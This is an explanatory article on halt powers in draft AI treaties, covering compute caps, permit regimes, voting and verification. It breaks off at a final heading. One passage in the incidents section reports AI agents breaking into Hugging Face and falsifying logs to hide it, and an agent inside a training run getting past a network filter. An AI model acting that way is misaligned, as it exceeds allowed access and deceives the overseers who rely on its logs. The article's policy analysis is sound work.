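# Emergency and halt provisions in draft international AI treaties

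## What a power to halt AI training is, and who holds one today

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published draft international agreements under which states would limit or stop the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All remain proposals. Some are full treaty texts with numbered articles, and others are looser policy plans. Most would give some person or body a halt power, meaning the legal authority to order that a training run, or a whole class of runs, stop or not begin.

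### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A program feeds the model data, measures how far its output falls from a target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this until the developer ends the run. The first phase, pre-training, uses a very large body of text. Post-training follows, and often includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Both phases change the parameters, so both count as training.

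The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps it takes. There are two ways to estimate it. For models of the standard design, a rule of thumb puts the total at about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need less. The other estimate is based on the hardware. It is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually in use, and the running time in seconds. A developer can work out the size of a run before starting it, and an inspector who knows which chips are in a building can estimate its maximum size without reading any code.

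The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published one of the draft treaties in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and focuses on hardware instead. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. That short supply chain is the basis for enforcing a compute threshold, which is the number of FLOP above which a training run must be reported, monitored or banned. MIRI's draft would ban any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By an estimate MIRI cites, about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the cap is less than a tenth of what leading developers had already used to train a single model.

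A model's danger depends on its capabilities, but FLOP measures only the computation used to train it. As MIRI acknowledges, better algorithms and chips make dangerous models easier to train. A fixed threshold therefore becomes more permissive every year that nobody revises it.

### Why stop a run before it finishes

MIRI argues that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. On that premise, a rule about releasing models comes too late, because the dangerous system would already exist. Many people reject the premise. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian survey of the debate, reports that other experts think the panic is exaggerated and hides existing problems, such as discriminatory algorithms and deepfakes.

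Some arguments for early stopping do not depend on any view about extinction. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and outsiders cannot be sure that its owner has deleted it. Several incidents in 2026 also happened before the models involved had reached any customer. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent inside an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. Neither event was close to a catastrophe, and OpenAI itself stopped the run in the second case.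 But both support the narrower point that a model can cause trouble outside the laboratory while its developer is still training or testing it.

### Standing prohibitions, emergency halts and five questions

A standing prohibition, such as MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, is a ban that applies from the start without any further decision. Nobody has to win a vote during a crisis for it to take effect, but the drafters have to choose the number without knowing what a training run of that size will be able to produce five years later.

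An emergency halt is a stop that a named person or body orders in response to new evidence of danger. It can catch a run that is within the permitted size but turns out to be more dangerous than expected. However, it works only if someone notices the danger, decides to order a halt and is obeyed before the run ends. A treaty can include both a cap and an emergency halt. In MIRI's November 2025 draft, an expert agency may pause a permitted run "if alarmed by its findings". A very low cap leaves little training to halt, so a draft with a strict cap and a minimal emergency clause may be tougher than one with an elaborate emergency procedure and no cap.

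Five questions bring out how each draft would work in practice.

- Who can trigger a halt? A trigger is the finding or event that permits or obliges someone to order one. The someone might be the head of an agency, a panel of scientists or a single government.
- By what vote? Under consensus any one member can block a decision. In a council of two states, that includes the state whose own company is doing the training.
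- On what evidence? Regulators may have very little. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, admitted in November 2026 that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).
- For how long? If a halt lapses unless the council renews it, those who want it to continue must find the votes. If it stands until the council lifts it, the burden falls on those who want to resume. Where one member can block, this detail may settle the outcome.
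- How would anyone know that the developer had obeyed? The same chips can train a model or serve customers, so a busy data centre proves nothing either way.

### Who can stop training in December 2026

AI developers can halt their own training, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of theirs in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the Hugging Face attack it paused part of its RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered the remaining training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed that pause to the escape of 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses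 Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to earlier incidents over the summer and added that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

For these pauses, the answer to nearly all five questions is "the company". It judged the evidence, chose the scope and kept the decision to restart. Press reports disagreed even about what triggered the pauses. The pauses show that a large developer can stop on short notice, which matters for any treaty, but they create no obligation for anyone to stop next time or for rivals to follow.

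Among public authorities, the European Commission has a formal power over individual models under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its general duties under the Act, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. On 11 September a Commission spokesman reminded journalists that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

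The Commission has moved slowly since, and three months after its powers began it was still establishing the facts. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. If the answers prove insufficient, the office may evaluate a model itself. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that investigations were possible, ECO reported.

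The larger limitation is that Article 93 concerns what a provider puts on the European market and does not mention training runs. On the plainer reading, a developer whose model the Commission withdraws can keep training the next one, although one could argue that a demand to reduce systemic risk also covers how a company trains.

The main instrument in the United States is a voluntary White House accord, signed on 29 September by President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described it as self-policing. The accord has no legal force, and its reported terms do not give the auditor or the government a right to stop a training run.

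Washington also controls chip exports. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a rule could conceivably cut short a training run on rented hardware. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the American position as a matter of keeping a technological lead, and a measure that slows only a rival falls far short of the mutual restraint that the draft treaties call for.

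### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have at least begun to talk about AI. They held a first exchange during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two official statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a reference to ASI.

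The results since then are modest. In November Bessent announced that the countries were establishing the direct channel and said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump also said both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

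None of these announcements commits either country to stop or limit training. The channel would carry warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. MIRI is more hopeful about where such steps could lead. Its suggested path to a treaty places secure channels between officials before any negotiated limit on training. A working channel would help answer the question about evidence, but not the other four questions.

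### The nearest clause in a signed treaty

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) calls the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 16, paragraph 4, requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for "certain uses" of AI systems that the party considers incompatible with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

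The duty is only to assess, so a party that assesses and then does nothing has complied. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that each party also decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether they call for a ban or something milder. The report adds that any ban should come with a review procedure and the possibility of reversal, which is more than the article provides on duration.

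Training mostly falls outside the convention. Article 3 leaves out national defence, allows parties to exempt activities that protect their national security, and excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. The research and development exclusion has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer might argue that an escape like the Hugging Face attack falls under that exception, but the remedy would still be a national assessment of certain uses.

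The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect more than three months after the fifth. In late October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and one ratification, by the EU. Even if the other four required ratifications had been made the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

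Hoxtell's account of the negotiations helps explain the mild wording. Many EU governments preferred wide participation to an ambitious text, and American officials pressed for a focus on public authorities' use of AI. The negotiators were writing about human rights, not systems that escape control, so their caution is imperfect evidence of what states would accept after a serious accident. But it gives some idea of how far the drafts below are from existing treaty law.

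### The drafts, by date

- 2023: the first treaty drafts, among them Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (November). Treaty text.
- 2023 onwards: the proposal of PauseAI, a campaign group, which keeps it on its website and revises it. Policy plan.
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI. Policy plan.
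- November 2024: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, with a longer paper in 2025. Policy plan, despite the name.
- September 2025: MIRI's draft treaty, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article-by-article treaty text.
- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Article-by-article treaty text, in fifteen articles.

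## The treaty drafts of 2023 and their emergency plans

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published their draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence in November 2023. They offered its fourteen short articles as a template for governments. Miotti worked at the time for Conjecture, an AI company, and a revised version from September 2025 names him as the only author. When Wasil posted the 2023 draft on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk, he invited others to strengthen it and to describe the compute limits in more detail. The drafters therefore expected other people to fill some of the gaps described below.

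### Two thresholds and a wider ban

The draft relies mainly on a standing prohibition. Under Article II, each state undertakes to ban developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system, civilian or military, above a Moratorium Threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. Between that and a lower Danger Threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, a developer may proceed if it can show that it follows appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessment and third-party audits.

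As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 30 billion parameters reaches the Moratorium Threshold after about 5.5 trillion tokens of text. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches the Danger Threshold after about 170 billion tokens. The Moratorium Threshold is 1,000 times higher, so a run that takes 30 days to reach it at a steady pace passes the Danger Threshold in the first 43 minutes. In practice, national regulators would have to know about every large run before it began, which would help whoever had to stop it later.

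The ban on possession goes further than a ban on training because the draft has no exception for existing models. A government that ratified the draft today would have to make its companies withdraw, and presumably delete, every leading model. That would be a much bigger halt than anything in the draft's emergency article, and the draft has no timetable for it.

Article II also bans human-level AI, artificial superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence", regardless of how much compute went into them. The draft's definition of superintelligence is broader than MIRI's because it includes any AI that exceeds human-level performance in "most or all domains". This second ban could cover a small but dangerous model. However, the draft assigns no one to decide which models the ban covers, so each government would judge its own companies' models.

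The draft also defines FLOP too narrowly, as single-precision operations, meaning arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of the arithmetic in large training runs on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because it is faster. On a literal reading, those operations would not count towards either threshold. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and a one-line amendment would fix it, but a company facing a halt would have a strong reason to raise the point.

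### Emergency plans and drills

Article IV commits each state to developing and testing one or more plans that demonstrate its capacity to "swiftly detect and halt" dangerous AI development, or to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The article gives an example of each: stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, and withdrawing access to the interface through which customers' software uses a model. States must repeat the tests at regular intervals and share information about AI capabilities in good faith.

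It is sensible to require rehearsals. An order to stop a run can fail for mundane reasons: the official on duty does not know whom to call, the data centre's operator disputes the order, or nobody can tell which of several jobs in the building to stop. A test on a harmless run would reveal such faults while they are still easy to fix.

But the draft does not specify how often a state must test its plan, whether other states may observe the tests, what happens after a failed test, or which official would give the order to carry out the plan. Article IV requires the capacity to halt a training run, but a state could formally comply even if its own law gave nobody the authority to use that capacity against an unwilling company. The article also joins its two aims with "or", so a government that had planned only how to cut off customers' access, and not how to halt training, might claim to have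 complied.

AI safety and security institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, might hold the missing authority. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that governments give them a formal role in crisis response before any crisis occurs. It also recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis. Under Article IV, such an institute could take charge of the national plan and run the drills, but it would still need the legal power to give orders to companies.

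A plan also depends on detection. To stop a run before it crosses 10²⁴ FLOP, an authority has to know how much computation the developer has already used. This is easy enough for a declared run, since the hardware estimate can also be used to forecast when the run will cross, but there is no such forecast for an undeclared one. Article V relies on self-reporting, with each state declaring the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced hardware. A commenter on LessWrong rightly objected that the draft never defines the phrase, since a developer could spread its chips over several sites, each too small to report. States also recognise in Article V that the system must allow for checks at declared sites and for the discovery of secret ones, but they promise only to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators.

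Article VIII may do more in the early years. It would require civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected breaches of the treaty, and require each state to protect whistleblowers who report to it or to a trusted international body. Employees often know what their company is training long before an outsider could infer it from electricity use. Virkkunen admitted that Brussels learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press, which suggests that a regulator can miss a lot even in a jurisdiction with an AI law.

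### When one government suspects another

If two rival states have ratified the treaty, one may learn that a company in the other is about to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run and that the company's government is doing nothing about it. The first state can use the hotline between leaders set up under Article VIII and share its evidence. Under Article XII, it can ask for consultations, followed by negotiation or another peaceful method both sides choose. If none of this works, it can turn to the UN Security Council, to which Article II has states report suspected development of highly dangerous AI.

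It cannot send inspectors, because the protocol for them does not yet exist. It also cannot call a vote on a halt, because the draft creates no international body with the power to order one and so has no voting rule for that decision. Only one government can stop the run, and it has so far chosen not to.

The Security Council is the only outside authority in this procedure, and it offers little protection against the two leading AI powers because the United States and China each have a veto. Article II's route to the Council applies to an "individual or group" suspected of developing a dangerous system. This clearly includes a company, but a government could argue that it excludes its own military project. Article VIII separately requires suspected breaches of the treaty to be reported but does not say to whom.

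The hotline resembles the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have been discussing since September 2026. A leader could use either one to ask the other side to stop a run, but the other side would decide whether to do so.

Article VI commits states only to negotiate in good faith to create a stronger institution, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the draft as a treaty to establish an international organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. If the negotiations succeeded, the new agency would verify compliance, research how to control powerful AI systems and adjust both thresholds. It could lift the Moratorium Threshold on "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

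Even this future agency has no stated power to stop an individual run. It could perhaps stop one by lowering the Moratorium Threshold below the amount of computation the run had already used, but this is an inference from the text, and the drafters do not mention it. It would also be a clumsy method, because the lower threshold would apply to every other developer. The text leaves the voting procedure for such a change to the negotiations.

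Until the agency exists, the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. Articles III and X allow them to review the threshold and discuss changes, but do not provide a way to adopt one. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a state with a large run under way could refuse a lower threshold. A yearly meeting may also be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who argue that compute thresholds should change as often as every couple of months.

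The ban has no expiry date. If a government stops a run at 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer cannot lawfully resume until the threshold is raised, which puts the burden on those who want to continue. Article XI lets each state regulate runs below the threshold more strictly than the treaty requires, so a halt of a smaller run would last as long as national law allowed.

A state can also withdraw by giving notice, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that it believes have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it remains bound for another six months. That gives the other parties some warning, but a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would only have to wait until the six months had passed. The treaty needs only two ratifications, from any two states, and enters into force 60 days after the second, so it could become binding law without applying to the United States or China.

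### MAGIC: one laboratory with permission to continue

The treaty's ban applies to every developer, but a plan Miotti had co-written a month earlier exempted a single international laboratory. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed this laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match or outperform people at most kinds of work. Member states would ban anyone else from training models above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested figure.

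The main argument for a monopoly is that it would allow dangerous training to be halted in time. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that an advanced system may improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished model would come too late. They argue that someone must monitor the training constantly and be able to abort it at the first "signs of dangerous capabilities", and that this is possible only if all such training takes place in one tightly controlled facility.

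They do not say who would give the order to abort. It might be the laboratory's director, its scientists or a council of member states, and the plan has no voting rule for any of them. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, combines MAGIC with a global compute cap. Under their proposal, innovation would proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it would be safe and beneficial. They name who would decide to continue, but not how many of them must agree or what happens if the leaders and the experts disagree.

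The plan is clearer about evidence and duration. MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to make them easier to interpret and more limited in what they can do. It would build more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. Without that proof, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. This default halt would have no time limit, and those who wanted to continue would have to show that it was safe. The standard is so demanding that a laboratory following it strictly might stall for years, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they have in mind.

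National governments would enforce the moratorium on everyone else by ordering cloud providers to refuse any training run above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track how much computing their customers use. The method is weaker against a company that trains in its own data centre, where there is no separate provider to refuse the run. The plan therefore adds longer-term controls on hardware, including a directory of chips and export restrictions against states that stay outside the treaty or break its rules. Member states would also verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to proposals for an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors would check hardware, if necessary inside data centres, or test models after development. They explicitly set aside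 the political feasibility of a moratorium and the legal rules needed to enforce it. They imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries would impose national moratoria first, followed by a treaty.

It would be harder to know whether MAGIC had obeyed its own rules. The laboratory would keep its sensitive systems off outside networks and divide its scientists into compartments. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements and could be imprisoned for breaking them. These measures are meant to prevent theft and leaks, but they would also make it difficult for member governments to discover that the laboratory had continued past a warning sign. The MAGIC plan has no whistleblower protection like that in the November treaty.

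### The dispute over the exception

The LessWrong commenter who complained about "large concentrations" had a larger objection to MAGIC. The treaty does not mention this consortium, and the commenter thought adding an exemption for it would be a very bad idea. The case for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If that is true, a system that escapes control is equally dangerous whether a company, an army or an international body built it.

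The commenter then argued that if the threshold is low enough that crossing it is surely safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, the commenter wrote, it is not safe for MAGIC to cross it either. The commenter also argued that people can accept a line that nobody may cross, but will not accept being told that a more responsible group will build the dangerous thing on their behalf.

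*Taking control* contains a partial reply, that a compute cap would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. A laboratory with no competitors can stop for a year, which a company usually cannot do. This answers the worry about haste but not the commenter's main point, that care may not help if nobody understands the system. The disagreement is over whether training in small steps inside an isolated building lowers the risk by much. Someone who thinks that early failures would be visible and containable has reason to want a laboratory like MAGIC, but the commenter thought that no amount of security would hold such a system.

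Article II of the November draft has no exemption, but the agency proposed in Article VI would do research on highly powerful AI systems and could lift the ban if it had evidence that it could build them safely. It might well want to train systems above the threshold to gather that evidence, so an exception for a single laboratory could return during the negotiations over the agency.

The same commenter also doubted Articles VII and IX. Article VII would distribute the benefits of safe AI worldwide, and the commenter suspected this might make some countries less willing to sign. Hausenloy and colleagues expect shared benefits to attract members, particularly states that would otherwise have no influence over the technology. Both could be right, because sharing might attract those states but deter the countries with the most to share, whose training the treaty most needs to stop. Article IX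 obliges states to negotiate an end to the AI arms race. The commenter asked what that would involve, and the article contains no steps or deadlines.

### TAISC: a shared laboratory with a ceiling

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), also from 2023, falls between the other two. Miotti and Wasil cite it as a "treaty blueprint". According to Scholefield and colleagues, TAISC would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also study safety and how to align AI with human intentions. The treaty would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even by the laboratory.

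| Proposal | Ordinary developers must stop at | The shared laboratory must stop at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | No such laboratory; a later agency might lift the ban |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed figure; it stops when it cannot prove safety |
| TAISC | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The ceiling partly answers the LessWrong objection, because it limits how far a mistaken laboratory could go and does not rely on anyone's judgement during a run. Experience since 2023 gives the ceiling some support, as developers have trained many models above 10²⁵ FLOP without a catastrophe. But a ceiling that was safe in 2023 may become unsafe as algorithms improve.

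TAISC would establish an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission, but Scholefield and colleagues don't report any emergency power for it or any vote by which it could stop a run below the ceilings. The only trigger they describe is the FLOP count, so anyone enforcing the treaty would need reliable figures for each run, including those of the joint laboratory.

*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for similar institutions. Its signatories want global compute thresholds with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve, a joint safety laboratory modelled on the physics centre CERN, and shared access to models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits. They also want an international commission to monitor compliance. This commission could report that a developer had crossed a threshold, but monitoring compliance does not by itself include the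 power to order the developer to stop.

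## The ControlAI and PauseAI plans: training stops unless an agency permits it

The 2023 drafts leave unclear who would order an unwilling developer to stop. The plans from two campaign groups, ControlAI and PauseAI, avoid part of that problem by requiring developers to get permission from an authority before starting a large training run. If the authority refuses or cannot reach a decision, the developer may not train.

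Requiring permission to train changes who benefits from a deadlock. Suppose a council of 15 states needs ten votes to act. Six states that sympathise with the developer could block a vote to halt a training run, whereas six worried states could block a vote to permit one. When training needs permission, the contested vote is the one to begin or resume it, and nobody has to win a vote during an emergency. By contrast, *Taking control* would have the international laboratory MAGIC build emergency infrastructure through which world leaders could halt AI development, but those leaders would still have to decide to use it.

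This advantage can disappear once a training run begins. If one permit covers the whole run, stopping it midway means revoking the permit, and a deadlocked council again lets training continue. If the permit expires every week, or after a certain amount of computation, the developer must keep getting permission to continue.

### ControlAI: national licences first

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a plan for dealing with the risk that AI causes human extinction. The group's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the American government, presents the plan as ControlAI's comprehensive policy proposal.

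The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass their own laws and set up their own institutions to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions, so that the controls survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers. In Phase 2, scientists would work on measuring intelligence and on designing AI that people can control.

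*Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, an essay on how such a treaty might fail, describes Phase 0 as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. A treaty would have to make clear whether the ban expires after 20 years or continues until someone lifts it. ControlAI wants a solution that lasts "at least 20 years", which better fits a ban that continues until lifted.

Starting with national law is probably faster than waiting for a treaty, but for a time each government would decide alone whether its own companies may train. A government that refused a licence would have no assurance that a rival had done the same. ControlAI wants a coordinated response but leaves it to Phase 1. Its executive summary describes the purpose of the international institutions but not their membership or voting.

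ControlAI's briefs for national lawmakers give more detail on how permission would work. They propose a training licence for any developer that plans to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, matching the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The plans would have to include shutdown procedures for systems that pose "unacceptable levels of risk". Cloud providers would need a separate compute licence. In the American version, the regulator's core power would be a three-tier licensing system, and it would also set safety standards and assess threats.

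The regulator would therefore have a shutdown plan and authority over the developer before training began. The 2023 treaty does not ensure this. The developer writes the plan and has an interest in making it look adequate, so the regulator could make a successful shutdown drill a condition of the licence.

The licence threshold is ten times the level at which Miotti and Wasil would ban training altogether. Since about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, a regulator would probably have to judge dozens of applications. That seems few enough to examine each one closely, although the regulator would depend on the applicants for much of its information.

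*A Narrow Path* also prohibits AI systems from improving other AI systems, whatever the size of the training run. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that this rule belonged in a safety plan, arguing that it would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The commenter preferred a less demanding plan with more "reactive policy", meaning measures that take effect once a danger appears. Under such a plan, someone would have to recognise the danger and win the argument for a halt while training continued, which is the difficulty that requiring permission is supposed to avoid.

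The condition is also hard to turn into treaty text. Developers routinely use AI models to write code and to produce training data for other models. A literal ban would cover much of this work, and a narrower ban would need a definition of improvement that an inspector could apply.

### PauseAI: one agency for the world

PauseAI (2024) would give the decision to an international body from the beginning. It proposes an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would approve new training runs above a certain size and the deployment of finished models. It suggests a threshold of one billion parameters for training runs.

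Under a stricter rule, developers could train the largest general-purpose systems only if the systems' safety "can be guaranteed". In the 2024 version, the rule covers any model that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 comparison with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt.

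A model's parameter count is known before training starts, so a trillion-parameter model needs a safety guarantee from the first step. Computation accumulates during training, and by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the same model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 1.7 trillion tokens. As algorithms improve, smaller models reach a given test score, so the test-score criterion, unlike the other two, covers more models without being revised. However, somebody has to predict the score before the model exists, and PauseAI does not say who. A developer with a strong interest in predicting 85% should not make the prediction.

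The suggested approval threshold of one billion parameters would be very low. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a single chip could finish the training in about three and a half days. A university department could train several such models in a month. An agency that had to approve each of them would receive a huge number of applications, and under a permission rule no training could start until the agency had approved it.

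A treaty could set a deadline after which an unanswered application counts as approved. That could be reasonable for small models, but for large ones it would undo the main benefit of requiring permission, because training would go ahead if the agency deadlocked.

PauseAI lists nine ways to detect training that the agency has not approved. Four concern chips: tracking GPUs (the processors used for most AI training), tracking where chips are located, having chips report on their own use, and inspecting the factories that make them. The others are inspecting data centres, inspecting AI developers, looking for unusual electricity use, looking for unusual financial transactions, and offering incentives to whistleblowers. These methods suit large training runs better than the small ones that the suggested approval threshold covers. A single H100 GPU draws less power than many electric heaters,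 so energy monitoring would not find it.

PauseAI also expects detection to become harder. It thinks that cheaper hardware and better algorithms may eventually let someone train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less. In response, it proposes considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving computer hardware. These measures go well beyond licensing training runs, since they would affect academic publishing and the whole computer industry. The proposal does not specify who would decide that an algorithm was too dangerous to publish.

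The 2024 and 2025 versions lack most of what a lawyer would need in a treaty text. PauseAI does not say who would govern the agency, how its members would vote, how long they could take to decide on an application or whether a developer could appeal. It calls for oversight during training runs but gives the overseers no explicit power to stop a run the agency has already approved, so a monitor who saw a model behave dangerously would have no clear authority to do more than report it.

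PauseAI has also changed its proposed route to a treaty. In 2024 it wanted every UN member state to sign. In 2025 it called for a faster way of making treaties, "impervious to vetoes by any single country", but insisted that both the United States and China take part. A conference can remove the formal veto by adopting a text by majority vote. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if American and Chinese participation is essential, either country can still defeat the plan by staying out.

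### The coalition veto

By April 2026 the proposal called the agency the AI Safety Agency and also gave signatory countries a veto. A "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" could block any deployment of a safe superhuman AI system (PauseAI, 2026). The coalition could also object to details, such as the system's instructions or the values its developers instil in it.

The clause does not state how large the coalition must be or how to measure its size. Under a one-third rule that counted countries, 65 of the UN's 193 members could block a deployment, even if all 65 were small. If the rule counted population instead, India and China could block one by themselves, so American negotiators would presumably care a great deal about which measure the treaty used.

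The veto applies to deployment, so a coalition could use it only after the system already existed. PauseAI relies on the agency's control over training to prevent an unsafe system. The veto addresses a separate worry, that one country or company might use a safe but extremely powerful system for its own ends. This is a real problem that few other drafts address, but a government that already had a superhuman system would be in a strong position to ignore the vote.

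If the agency cannot agree on whether to approve a training run, the run does not start. But if the agency has approved a deployment and the opposing countries cannot agree on a veto, the deployment goes ahead. Governments that feared a system's political effects more than technical failure might therefore prefer a rule that required a coalition to approve a deployment rather than one that required a coalition to stop it.

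### Building the permit into the chip

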